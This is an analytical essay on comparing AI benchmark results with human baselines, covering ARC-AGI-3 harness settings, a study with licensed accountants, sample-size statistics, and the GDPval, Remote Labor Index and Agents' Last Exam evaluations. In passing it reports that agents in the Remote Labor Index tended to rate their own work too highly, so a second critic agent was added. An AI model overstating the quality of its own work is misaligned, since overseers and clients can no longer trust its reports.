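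Test makers usually keep questions private so that models can't train on them, but a model can still learn the general form of a test. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation publishes puzzles made of coloured grids, which models receive as grids of numbers. *ARC-AGI-3 (2026)*, the foundation's technical report on its latest test, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while solving a puzzle. Those are the puzzles' colour codes, but the foundation's instructions didn't mention the codes or the name of the test. This is good evidence that the model had trained on many such puzzles, though not that it had seen the private ones.

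### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much can depend on the harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. The benchmark consists of 135 small games with no instructions. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. An AI system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. If h is the human reference number for a level and a is the number the AI needed, then

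level score = (h / a)²

with a cap that allows only a little extra credit for beating the reference. An AI that needs 20 actions where people need 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%.

The ARC Prize foundation tried to match conditions for people and AI systems. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the 458 human testers got the same information as the AI systems, including the list of available actions but not the goal. But people had one attempt at each game, with a 30-minute cutoff, while the foundation stopped an AI after five times the human number of actions on a level. People also used buttons and a keyboard, while the models read a text version of each screen.

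The human reference for each level, h, is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it leaves out people who got stuck and doesn't represent the average person. An earlier version used the second-best player, but the foundation dropped it because it rewarded luck. The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two testers, usually out of about ten, finished each one. In the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

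That article, published in July, criticised the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the history once it grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol could see a record of its recent moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning between turns, and the other summarises old history instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

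In September the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra both ways and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while its Provider Adapter harness keeps the reasoning and uses the summaries. The foundation ran both on a set of unpublished games, at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
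|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The argument for the lower figure is that every model takes the test through the same simple interface, so nobody's added engineering is counted as the model's ability. ARC Prize also believes that a truly general AI should be able to win under those conditions. Harnesses can inflate scores. In earlier tests, researchers built harnesses while looking at a few of the public games. One of these raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the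 model* made a similar objection to Astra's 99.9%.

The argument for the higher figure is that people keep their thoughts between moves. A human tester who forgot every plan after each button press, and had only a short note, would probably do much worse too. The two settings also contain no information about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, as ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepting general settings available to all customers. He conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

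The 99.9% result is the fairer comparison with people because the setup behind it removes an obstacle that the human testers never faced. Without that obstacle, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting, and at maximum effort it used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels. The 62.7% result is still useful for comparing models that have to manage their own notes. The Provider Adapter may slightly favor Astra, because the testers had no scratch pad and a stored record of reasoning is more exact than human memory. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third setup, where it could write and run its own programs, and Astra built a maze solver for one game. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined work of the model and its tools, since the testers had nothing like them.

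The 62.7% can't be compared directly with the average tester's 48% because they come from different sets of games. ARC Prize says in its current testing policy that the public games, which OpenAI used for its estimate, are harder than the unpublished ones used for Astra.

### Two ways to misjudge a machine

Millière and Rathkopf warn against two opposite errors. One is to credit a machine with an ability when it got the result through a shortcut. The ARC Prize Foundation deliberately built an example, releasing a harness that scores 100% on all the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The harness replays moves that people had made, so its score doesn't show that it can learn a new game.

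The other error is to deny that a machine has an ability because it doesn't show it in a human way. Researchers make this error when they assume that every failure reveals a missing ability, as in the early verdict on nested sentences. They also make it when they dismiss a correct answer because the machine reached it by an unfamiliar method. Suppose one program stores a huge list of sums and another uses a general procedure for addition that no person would use. Only the second can add, because the first fails on any sum outside its list. While playing ARC-AGI-3, Astra devised a code-like shorthand for its notes, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". People don't usually play games this way, but the method worked on games that were new to the model.

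Someone defending a machine can always blame a poor result on another obstacle, and Lampinen notes that critics of the competence idea call it unfalsifiable for this reason. The best protection is to name the obstacle, remove it and run the test again. Lampinen's examples and the two ARC-AGI-3 settings passed that check. Nim did not, because he was still not fluent after being taught sign language.

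Researchers can also expect too much of people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring a machine against an inflated idea of human ability. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) asked 117 people to answer questions from nine AI benchmarks on social and common-sense reasoning. On average, their answers agreed with the official ones 69.7% of the time. On one benchmark, about recognising supportive remarks, agreement was 45%, which is below chance. Some of the disagreement reflects doubtful answer keys, and the participants also moved sliders instead of picking an option. But a model that scored 75% on such a test would look flawed, even though it agreed with the key more often than the participants did on average.

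### Equal conditions or normal ones

Experimenters have two reasonable ways to set up a comparison. They can make the conditions as equal as possible, which suits questions about the abilities of a person or a machine. Or they can let each side work as it normally does, with a professional using reference books, software and colleagues, and an AI running in the kind of harness its customers use.

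A test meant to inform questions about jobs needs normal working conditions, because those are the conditions in which an employer would use people or machines. The Microsoft study may show who diagnoses better from the case file alone, but a hospital wouldn't make its doctors work without search engines or colleagues. A company that buys access to Astra has no reason to switch off its memory. Removing both sides' usual support can still skew the comparison, since one side may depend on it much more than the other.

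Normal conditions are harder to define than equal ones. An AI company will naturally test its model in the best setup it has, with complete instructions (as in GDPval) and every file in place, while many employers have scattered records and old software. If a firm can't connect the AI to its accounts, the AI will do its bookkeeping badly, however capable it is. Normal conditions for people are also changing. Many professionals now use AI at work every day, so a test that forbids it measures a way of working that some of them have given up.

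A description of the result should also include its cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. A puzzle game isn't a job, and AI prices change quickly, but at those prices Astra scored higher and cost about 26 times as much per game as a person.

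## Measuring how well people do

The meaning of "human level" depends on which people the AI is compared with. An AI that finished 70% of the ARC-AGI-3 games it played would do much better than the human testers did on average, but would fall short of the 100% that the ARC Prize Foundation gives for humans.

Researchers can compare an AI with the general public, average workers, qualified experts, the best individual they can find, or a team. They must also decide how to recruit and motivate people, how long to give them and how to summarise their scores. Any of these choices can change the human score by ten points or more.

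### Twelve accountants and Claude

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes an experiment at Mercor, a company that hires professionals to create tests and training data for AI developers. Mercor recruited 12 accountants who held the US certified public accountant licence and had about five and a half years' experience on average. They worked on four month-end closes, in which an accountant settles a company's books for the month. Each close required them to find the right numbers in the company's working files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

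Without AI, the accountants scored about 37% on average, with scores from zero to about 90%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made 20 attempts, got all of them right and took less than ten minutes each time. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but Claude's perfect score left no room for improvement, so Barton compared the unaided accountants with the model alone. He estimates that each grading criterion met cost $0.21 for Claude and $10.35 for the accountants, at the median US accountant's wage. The accountants' cost is high partly because they got so much wrong, but if they had scored twice as well in the same time, it would still have been about 25 times Claude's.

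The tasks were simplified versions of ones from APEX-Accounting, a much harder benchmark. *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) reports results for nine models on the benchmark's 160 full tasks. The best model met 56.4% of the grading criteria, and the most consistent one solved only 2.6% of the tasks in all eight of its attempts. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, a leaderboard with 100 tasks, lists a top score of 71.5%. Claude's perfect record applies to medium-length tasks with clear instructions, and there is no reason to expect it on the full versions. A fair human score on the full versions would be hard to get, because a group of experts can spend tens of hours building one such task, and Barton doubts that one person could complete it without similar time and help.

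Even the simplified tasks put people at a disadvantage. The task writers had originally designed them to make models fail, so they contain realistic but well-hidden requirements that build on one another, and overlooking one number could ruin a score. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no history with the company. The task writers expected 30% from a junior accountant and 55% from a mid-level one, so a mean of 37% doesn't suggest that the participants were unusually weak or careless. The result suggests instead that the test measured attention to detail under awkward conditions, a small part of an accountant's job and one that suits AI.

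Mercor has a commercial interest in the result. It runs its accounting benchmark for AI developers on request, and its job advertisement *Corporate / Controllership Accountant* offers $80 to $120 an hour for writing training data for a leading AI lab. A headline about AI beating accountants advertises both services. But the company also published the much less flattering results on the full benchmark, and Barton says the study doesn't show that accountants are replaceable. The finding would be more convincing if a team with nothing to sell repeated it on tasks it chose itself.

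### Which people

Whether AI beats people in accounting also depends on which people it is compared with. OpenAI's GPT-5, an older model, scored about 69% on the same tasks, well above the average participant and the 55% that the task writers expected from a mid-level accountant, but below the best human score of about 90%. The label "junior" is also debatable for licensed accountants with more than five years' experience.

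A team is harder to beat than any of its members. Suppose five people each solve 40% of a set of problems, and one person's successes are unrelated to another's. The chance that all five miss a given problem is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the team solves about 92%. An AI that solved 60% would beat every member but solve far fewer problems than the team. Real teams gain less, because members tend to find the same problems hard and have to agree on whose answer is right. Some forecasting contests compare a team of professionals with a team of bots.

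Which people to test depends on the question. An employer would want to compare AI with the people it would otherwise hire. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which addresses general ability, proposes a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample would be a poor baseline for accounting, since most adults have never closed a company's books. Tests of dangerous biological knowledge usually compare AI with experts, because developers and governments often treat expert-level performance as the point where the risk becomes serious.

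*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) criticizes AI researchers for often measuring human performance on people who are easy to recruit, such as graduate students and collaborators. It recommends placing an AI's result on the whole distribution of human performance to show what proportion of people would do as well. This is more informative than a single average, but it requires a far larger and more varied sample than most studies have.

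### Recruiting and screening

Researchers usually exclude participants who don't pay attention, and they should also exclude anyone who has seen the answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of questions meant to be easy for people, barred anyone who had written or reviewed a question from answering it. Four people tried each of 315 draft questions with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and 80.3% of their answers were correct.

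The benchmark's makers then removed every question that fewer than three of the four people had solved, made further cuts, and kept 136 questions, on which the four people had scored 90.8%. The filter makes sense for a test of things that people find easy, but it raises the human score without any change in people's ability. It also lets some questions in by luck. If each person has a 50% chance of solving a question, at least three of the four will solve it about 31% of the time, and it will pass the filter with a human score of 75% or 100%. Four new people would therefore probably score lower on the final set than the first four did.

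Even qualified people may need time to prepare for an expert task. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, used 24 researchers who had worked at organisations such as Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research. The study paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review before starting. This preparation makes the baseline demanding and well suited to testing claims that AI beats experts, but the results probably overstate how well a researcher would do on a problem they had no time to prepare for.

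### Pay and time limits

People paid a flat fee have little reason to try hard, and if they don't, the AI looks better than it is. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) paid participants $5 to answer multiple-choice questions, some alone and some with a chatbot, plus 10 cents for each correct answer. With 12 questions per person, the bonus was worth little more than a dollar. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, paid participants $340 for a session of about four and a half hours, or roughly $75 an hour.

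Soohak's human test had 79 problems, which leaves under three and a half minutes for each if one person attempts them all. Participants could use programming tools, algebra software and the internet, but not language models, and they got no credit for partial solutions. The models got one attempt at each problem. A mathematician who spent an hour on one problem could run out of time for many others, so the score partly measures speed. Speed matters to employers, but it is a different ability from being able to solve a problem at all, and in RE-Bench, whether AI or people did better depended on the time limit.

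### Participants who secretly use AI

A newer threat is that paid participants may use a chatbot to do the work. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran an online survey about drones in mid-2025 and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They flagged people who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. This included 8% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform popular with academics, and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs. Every Prolific participant denied using AI, including the flagged ones. The researchers could not confirm who had used it, so the figures are estimates.

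The researchers tried two countermeasures, with mixed results. When they asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they flagged nobody, but they had flagged only four people (8%) in the original group, so the drop could be chance. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI. They also found that 29.4% gave very poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

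If the same thing happens in a test of skill, part of the "human" score comes from AI. This would usually raise the human score on tasks that AI does well and hide some of AI's lead. But it can also lower the score, because people who cheat may be careless in general. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67.4% of the flagged participants passed a simple comprehension question, compared with 90.9% of the others. Licensed professionals may be less tempted to cheat than people filling in a $1.25 survey, although a bonus for correct answers gives anyone a reason to do so. Supervised testing in person is safer, but it costs more and limits who can take part.

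### What a dozen people can show

Many human baselines come from a dozen people or fewer. Suppose an AI scores 60% on a test and twelve professionals score 20, 35, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 60, 65, 70, 75 and 85. Their mean is 55%, so a journalist could write the headline "AI outperforms professionals".

But if the two weakest had been busy that week, and their replacements had scored 75 and 85, the mean would have been about 64% and the AI would have lost. The usual way to measure this kind of luck is the standard error of the mean, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of people:

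standard error = s / √n = 18.2 / √12 ≈ 5.3 percentage points

For twelve people, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.2 standard errors to each side of the mean, here from 43% to 67%. The AI's 60% is inside the interval, so the data can't show whether the AI beats the average professional.

The claim can easily be wrong. Suppose the whole profession would average 63%, with the same spread of scores, so the AI is slightly worse than the average professional. In about 28% of studies that tested 12 randomly chosen professionals, the group would still average less than the AI's 60%, and the AI would appear to win. With 120 professionals, this would happen in fewer than 5% of studies.

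*Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, gave a best estimate that GPT-5 was at the 98th percentile of human performance, but its human sample was only five people. After allowing for the small numbers of people and questions and for variation between the model's runs, the lower bound at 95% confidence was the 86th percentile.

This problem doesn't undermine Mercor's main result. Even if the accountants' scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% interval for their average would run from about 18% to 56%, far below Claude's 100%. But an interval that wide makes it hard to say when AI first overtook them. Barton reports that OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' 37% average in spring 2025, but the true average for similar accountants could be well above or below 37%. A larger sample would still be biased if accountants who accept paid test work differ from the rest of the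 profession.

Claude's sample is small too. Twenty successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, and all twenty came from the same four tasks.

### Abandoned attempts and the choice of average

How researchers treat people who give up can also decide the result. Suppose the two weakest of the twelve professionals had abandoned the test. If the researchers leave them out, the other ten average 60.5% and beat the AI's 60%. If the researchers count them as zeros, the average falls to 50.4% and the AI wins. Counting people who quit as zeros is reasonable when an employer would get nothing from an unfinished job, but not when someone left because their computer broke. Leaving them out is risky because people who quit were usually struggling. The ARC Prize Foundation deliberately leaves them out of its reference number.

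On longer tasks, more people drop out and each attempt costs more. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI on long software tasks, has no human baselines for some of its longest ones.

The best person's score has a different problem, because it tends to rise with the number of people tested. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two people will on average score about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of twelve about 1.6. With a standard deviation of 18 points, those gaps are about 10 and 29 points. TasteVal has at least two experts try each task and uses the best attempt. That is a higher standard than the average expert's score, but a lower one than the best of twelve.

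For most questions about jobs, the mean is the most useful figure, because an employer with many workers gets roughly average performance from them. The median is better when a few extreme scores would distort the mean. Either should come with the full range of scores, since a machine that beats the average worker may still do worse than a large share of workers.

### How the test conditions change the human score

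*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked at how researchers report human scores on benchmarks that ask questions about pictures. Of the 101 benchmark papers it checked, 49 gave a human baseline. Only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Twenty-eight gave a human score without saying how many people it came from. The original studies may have been careful, as Kang and colleagues point out, but readers can't tell from the papers.

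They then tested how much these details matter, using 960 two-choice questions from ten benchmarks. Participants saw the picture either for 80 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to move around it, or for as long as they wanted. They read the question either before and after the picture, or only after it. The table gives the accuracy of the online participants.

| Time to look | Question only after the picture | Question before and after |
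|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| As long as they wanted | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Of the 20 AI models in the study, 13 did better than people who saw the picture for only 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards. Only 6 did better than people who knew the question and could take their time. Few benchmark makers would show a picture so briefly when measuring ordinary human ability, so a typical published score is less uncertain than the drop from 13 to 6 suggests. A more realistic choice is whether to show people with unlimited time the question first, which changed accuracy by about five points.

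Published human scores can nevertheless differ greatly from what other researchers find. On V\*, a benchmark that tests finding small details in large pictures, the published human score is 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' participants reached at most 60.6%. They couldn't zoom in, and some details may have been too small to see on the screen. This is one reason Kang and colleagues don't treat even their best condition as the limit of human ability. For future tests, they recommend showing the question first, letting people look for as long as they like and allowing them to zoom when details matter.

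### What a report should include

Many of these problems matter less when researchers report their methods clearly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for AI developers' tests of chemical and biological knowledge, and its items on human baselines would suit most other comparisons too.

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | How the researchers recruited them, with any likely bias |
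| Scores | A suitable summary, such as the mean | A measure of uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and tools available | How the researchers motivated people, the time a typical question took, and any problems |
| If there is no human baseline | A reason, and another way to interpret the AI's score | Details supporting the reason, and the strengths and weaknesses of the substitute |

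Acceptable reasons for having no human baseline include prohibitive cost, legal obstacles and weaker models already far exceeding experts on the task. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could get full marks for describing a badly designed study, though the description would make the study's flaws easier to spot.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three developers' reports with the standard. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models on six tests but gave no scores for human experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that Gemini beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

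Even this comparison was uneven. On a test about troubleshooting virology experiments, the experts had to pick every correct answer, while Gemini had to pick only one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% when it had to pick one answer and 44% when it had to pick all the correct ones, so the format alone could account for a lead of about 15 points over the experts.

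## Judging finished work

The accountants in Mercor's study had to produce specific numbers, so researchers could mark their work against an answer key. Most professional work has no such key, because two good architects, for example, will draw different floor plans for the same flat. To judge whether an AI's work is as good as a person's, researchers usually ask experts which of two deliverables (finished pieces of work) they prefer, ask whether a paying client would accept the AI's version, or write a program that checks it.

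GPT-5.5 has taken a well-known test of each kind, with very different results. It matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, where experts say whose work they prefer, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Sun and colleagues found that it passed 24.0% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam, where programs do most of the checking. On the Remote Labor Index, where evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the work, it completed 6.3% of the projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The center, a nonprofit, built the index with the company Scale AI.

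### Blind preference: GDPval

GDPval compares a model's work with that of a professional in the occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt the 220 tasks in the published subset three times. Other professionals from the same occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained their choices. Three graders judged each attempt, which makes 220 × 3 × 3 = 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading a single model could take a working year of expert time.

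The result is the win-or-tie rate. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model that is exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If graders call a tie in a share t of comparisons, two equally good workers would each score

(1 − t)/2 + t = 50% + t/2

With ties in a tenth of the comparisons, a model that matched the professionals would win or tie 55% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 study, scored 47.6%, close to the professionals but still behind them. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 67.3%, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3%, GPT-5.4 83.0% and GPT-5.5 84.9%.

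The jump from 47.6% is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of the leading models could be. OpenAI's Pro versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, which it offers for harder questions, scored 82.3% and 82.0%, slightly lower than the ordinary versions. With only 220 tasks, chance could move a score near 85% by almost five points in either direction.

The graders' verdicts are also noisy. Patwardhan and colleagues gave a verdict 1 point if it favoured the model, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it favoured the person. They defined the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their points. Average agreement was 71%. Coin flips with no ties would give 50%, so the experts did better than chance but often disagreed. Random disagreement pulls scores towards the middle, so it may have raised the scores of the weakest early models slightly and lowered those of the strongest recent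 ones.

A second round of grading showed similar noise. Patwardhan and colleagues sent GPT-5's losses to new experts, and about 23% of the new verdicts favored the model. Another 29% rated its work bad or catastrophic, including the roughly 3% with mistakes as serious as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Almost half rated it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. The 23% doesn't mean that GPT-5's score was too low, because this check covered only its losses, and new graders would probably have overturned some of its wins too.

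The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames, but the text itself sometimes revealed its source. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. A grader who recognised AI work might mark it down because they disliked AI or up because they admired it, so it's hard to say which way this biased the scores. OpenAI was also testing its own models against its competitors', but a competitor's model came first in the original study, which makes deliberate favouritism less of a worry.

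Preferences depend on presentation as well as content. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 did best on following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude led on every file type except plain text, where GPT-5 led but all the models had low win rates. Part of the reason may be that slides and spreadsheets give a model a chance to impress with formatting. Patwardhan and colleagues also warn that plain text and slides come from different occupations, so the difference between file types may come from the work itself.

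To test the effect of formatting, researchers told GPT-5 to turn its files into images and inspect them before submitting. The new instructions eliminated the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and cut the share of its PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors from 86% to 64%. Graders preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. That gain came from presentation alone, since the instructions added no knowledge of the occupations.

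GDPval measures performance on tasks that come with a full written brief. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI shortened the prompts, but the drop can't simply be subtracted from the headline scores because OpenAI measured it on an earlier version of the task set.

OpenAI published no new comparison with professionals when it launched its next-generation model, GPT-6 Astra. Its tables compared the model with its rivals on dozens of tests but left out GDPval, and OpenAI gave no reason for the omission. One plausible explanation is that models score 85% on GDPval, which leaves little room to show improvement. Patwardhan and colleagues had anticipated this problem and suggested replacing the human baseline with increasingly strong models. That would keep the test useful for comparing models, but it would no longer show how they compare with people.

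### Acceptance against paid work: the Remote Labor Index

Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index see the client's brief, the input files, the professional's deliverable and the AI's. They treat the professional's work as the reference, so the comparison is not blind. Mazeika and colleagues told them to judge as a reasonable client would, not by personal taste. The evaluators choose one of three grades.

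| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The AI's work meets the brief less well than the reference or is much lower in quality, and a reasonable client would reject it |
| 2 | The AI's work meets the brief as well as the reference, and a reasonable client would accept it |
| 3 | As for grade 2, and the AI's work is better overall |

Three people grade each project independently and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects with a grade of 2 or 3.

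Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. This was a particular problem in design, where a brief can't list everything that makes a logo look amateurish. They switched to a single overall judgement. Evaluators had up to 20 minutes to make it and took 11.4 minutes on average.

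Such quick judgements were probably good enough in 2025, because most of the failures were obvious. The evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some deliverables had more than one of these faults. One typical failure was an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly audio editing, image generation, report writing and simple data visualisations.

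The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this figure isn't comparable with GDPval's 71% because they rejected almost all the work. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the projects at random would agree on 0.97² + 0.03² = 94.2% of them. The 94.4% figure is therefore little evidence of how well evaluators handle close cases. When they compared two AI deliverables with each other, a finer judgement, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, and gave directly opposite answers in only 5.9% of cases.

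Close cases are now common because scores have risen quickly. Manus, the best agent in October 2025, completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety published scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. When Clark (2026) first reported the update in *Import AI 464*, the figure for Fable 5 was 16.1%, a negligible difference. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at high effort, about 99 projects, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had each completed about 21%.

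Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a public leaderboard, gives no margin of error for the automation rate, but the number of projects allows a rough estimate. For a score near 41%, the margin is about six points either way, so chance can't explain Fable 5.2's lead. The differences between the 2025 agents are much less certain, because Manus came first with six projects and Gemini 2.5 Pro last with two.

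Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% by July 2026 came from a better setup. In 2025 each agent could spend up to $30 per project. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, and gave agents up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when the task needed one, and more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second AI agent to criticise each deliverable and send it back for revision, because the first agent tended to rate its own work too highly. These changes make the test more like actual use.

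The standard is demanding. One client wanted an existing engagement ring redesigned around a different cut of stone, and asked for a 3D model and realistic pictures. Fable 5's version was far better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety showed this and two other Fable 5 deliverables and judged that a client would not have accepted any of them.

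Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to agree less as the AI's work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. An updated agreement figure would be informative now, because two evaluators who each accepted 41% of projects at random would agree only about 52% of the time. Agreement near 94% today would therefore be strong evidence that their judgements are reliable.

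### Automatic checks: Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam replaces most human judgement with software. The agent works on a virtual computer and saves its output in a folder. A program compares the output with a reference that the agent can't see. Depending on the task, the program may require an exact match, allow numbers to differ within a tolerance, measure the distance between two 3D surfaces, or play a game with fixed inputs and check whether the same things happen.

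Many tasks combine a gate with a score:

task score = g × q

Here g is 1 if the work passes a basic requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and q is a quality measure between 0 and 1. For example, an agent might write instructions for a machine that cuts metal. If the cutting tool would crash into something, g is 0 and the task scores zero, however precise the rest of the path is. Otherwise, the program measures how closely the finished surface matches the reference. Other tasks average a list of yes-or-no checks.

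Sun and colleagues report both the pass rate, which counts only tasks with full marks, and the mean score, which includes partial credit. The table gives both for two of the best agents in their original study.

| Tier | Codex with GPT-5.5, pass rate | Mean score | Claude Code with Fable 5, pass rate | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 38.1% | 64.7% | 34.3% | 63.4% |
| Full-Spectrum | 22.7% | 36.0% | 20.9% | 34.1% |
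| Last-Exam | 0.0% | 11.2% | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| All tasks | 24.0% | not given | 22.0% | not given |

No agent passed more than one of the 38 tasks in the Last-Exam tier (2.6%). GPT-5.5 passed between 19.1% and 24.0% of all the tasks, depending on the harness (the software around the model).

Scores have risen since then. *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helped to fund the test, covers 122 public tasks and gives only overall results, so the results by tier can't be updated. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi 3.1 Pro, both at 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%. An earlier list from Snorkel AI had Opus 5.5 at 38.2% and Astra at 34.2%. Both models kept the same names, so their increases of five and eight points probably came from a change in the tasks or the setup. The rise from 24.0% to 45.9% therefore only partly reflects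 better models.

Readers also have to check whether a figure is a pass rate or a mean score. OpenAI's launch announcement gives Astra 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which is far above its pass rate on either of Snorkel's lists and is almost certainly a mean score. The two measures differ widely even for the best agent. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of the tasks but had a mean score of 77.4%, so it averaged about 58% of the marks on the tasks it failed ((77.4 − 45.9) / 54.1). An employer who could easily finish a half-done job would care about the mean score, and one who needed to use the work as it came would care about the pass rate.

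The published results include no human score. The practitioners who supplied the projects had completed them at work, often over days or weeks, and expert reviewers checked the reference answers. But it's still unclear how often another qualified person would get full marks under the agents' conditions, which include a five-hour limit. That rate could be well below 100%, since Mercor's licensed accountants averaged 37% on tasks from their own profession, and a second expert might make a reasonable choice that the checking program doesn't recognise. So nobody can tell from the agent's 45.9% pass rate whether it did better or worse than a person would.

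Automatic checks are easy to repeat and apply the same criteria to every agent, but they only find what their designers thought to look for. A program can verify that a building model has the right dimensions without detecting that the building is ugly. A check can also fail good work if its tolerance is too tight. Reviewers try to catch both errors before they admit a task, and they reject any task whose only proposed check is asking an AI whether the result looks right. A minority of tasks, such as those that produce video, still need an AI judge, which answers narrow yes-or-no questions about the result.

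### Why one model scores 85%, 24% and 6%

Differences in the work are probably the largest cause of the gaps between GPT-5.5's scores. The median task in GDPval's published subset takes a professional 5 hours, and the prompt specifies what to produce and where to find the information. The median project in the Remote Labor Index takes more than twice as long, and the average is 28.9 hours. Those projects also involve far more video, 3D design and architecture, which require software that agents use badly and visual checks that agents often skip.

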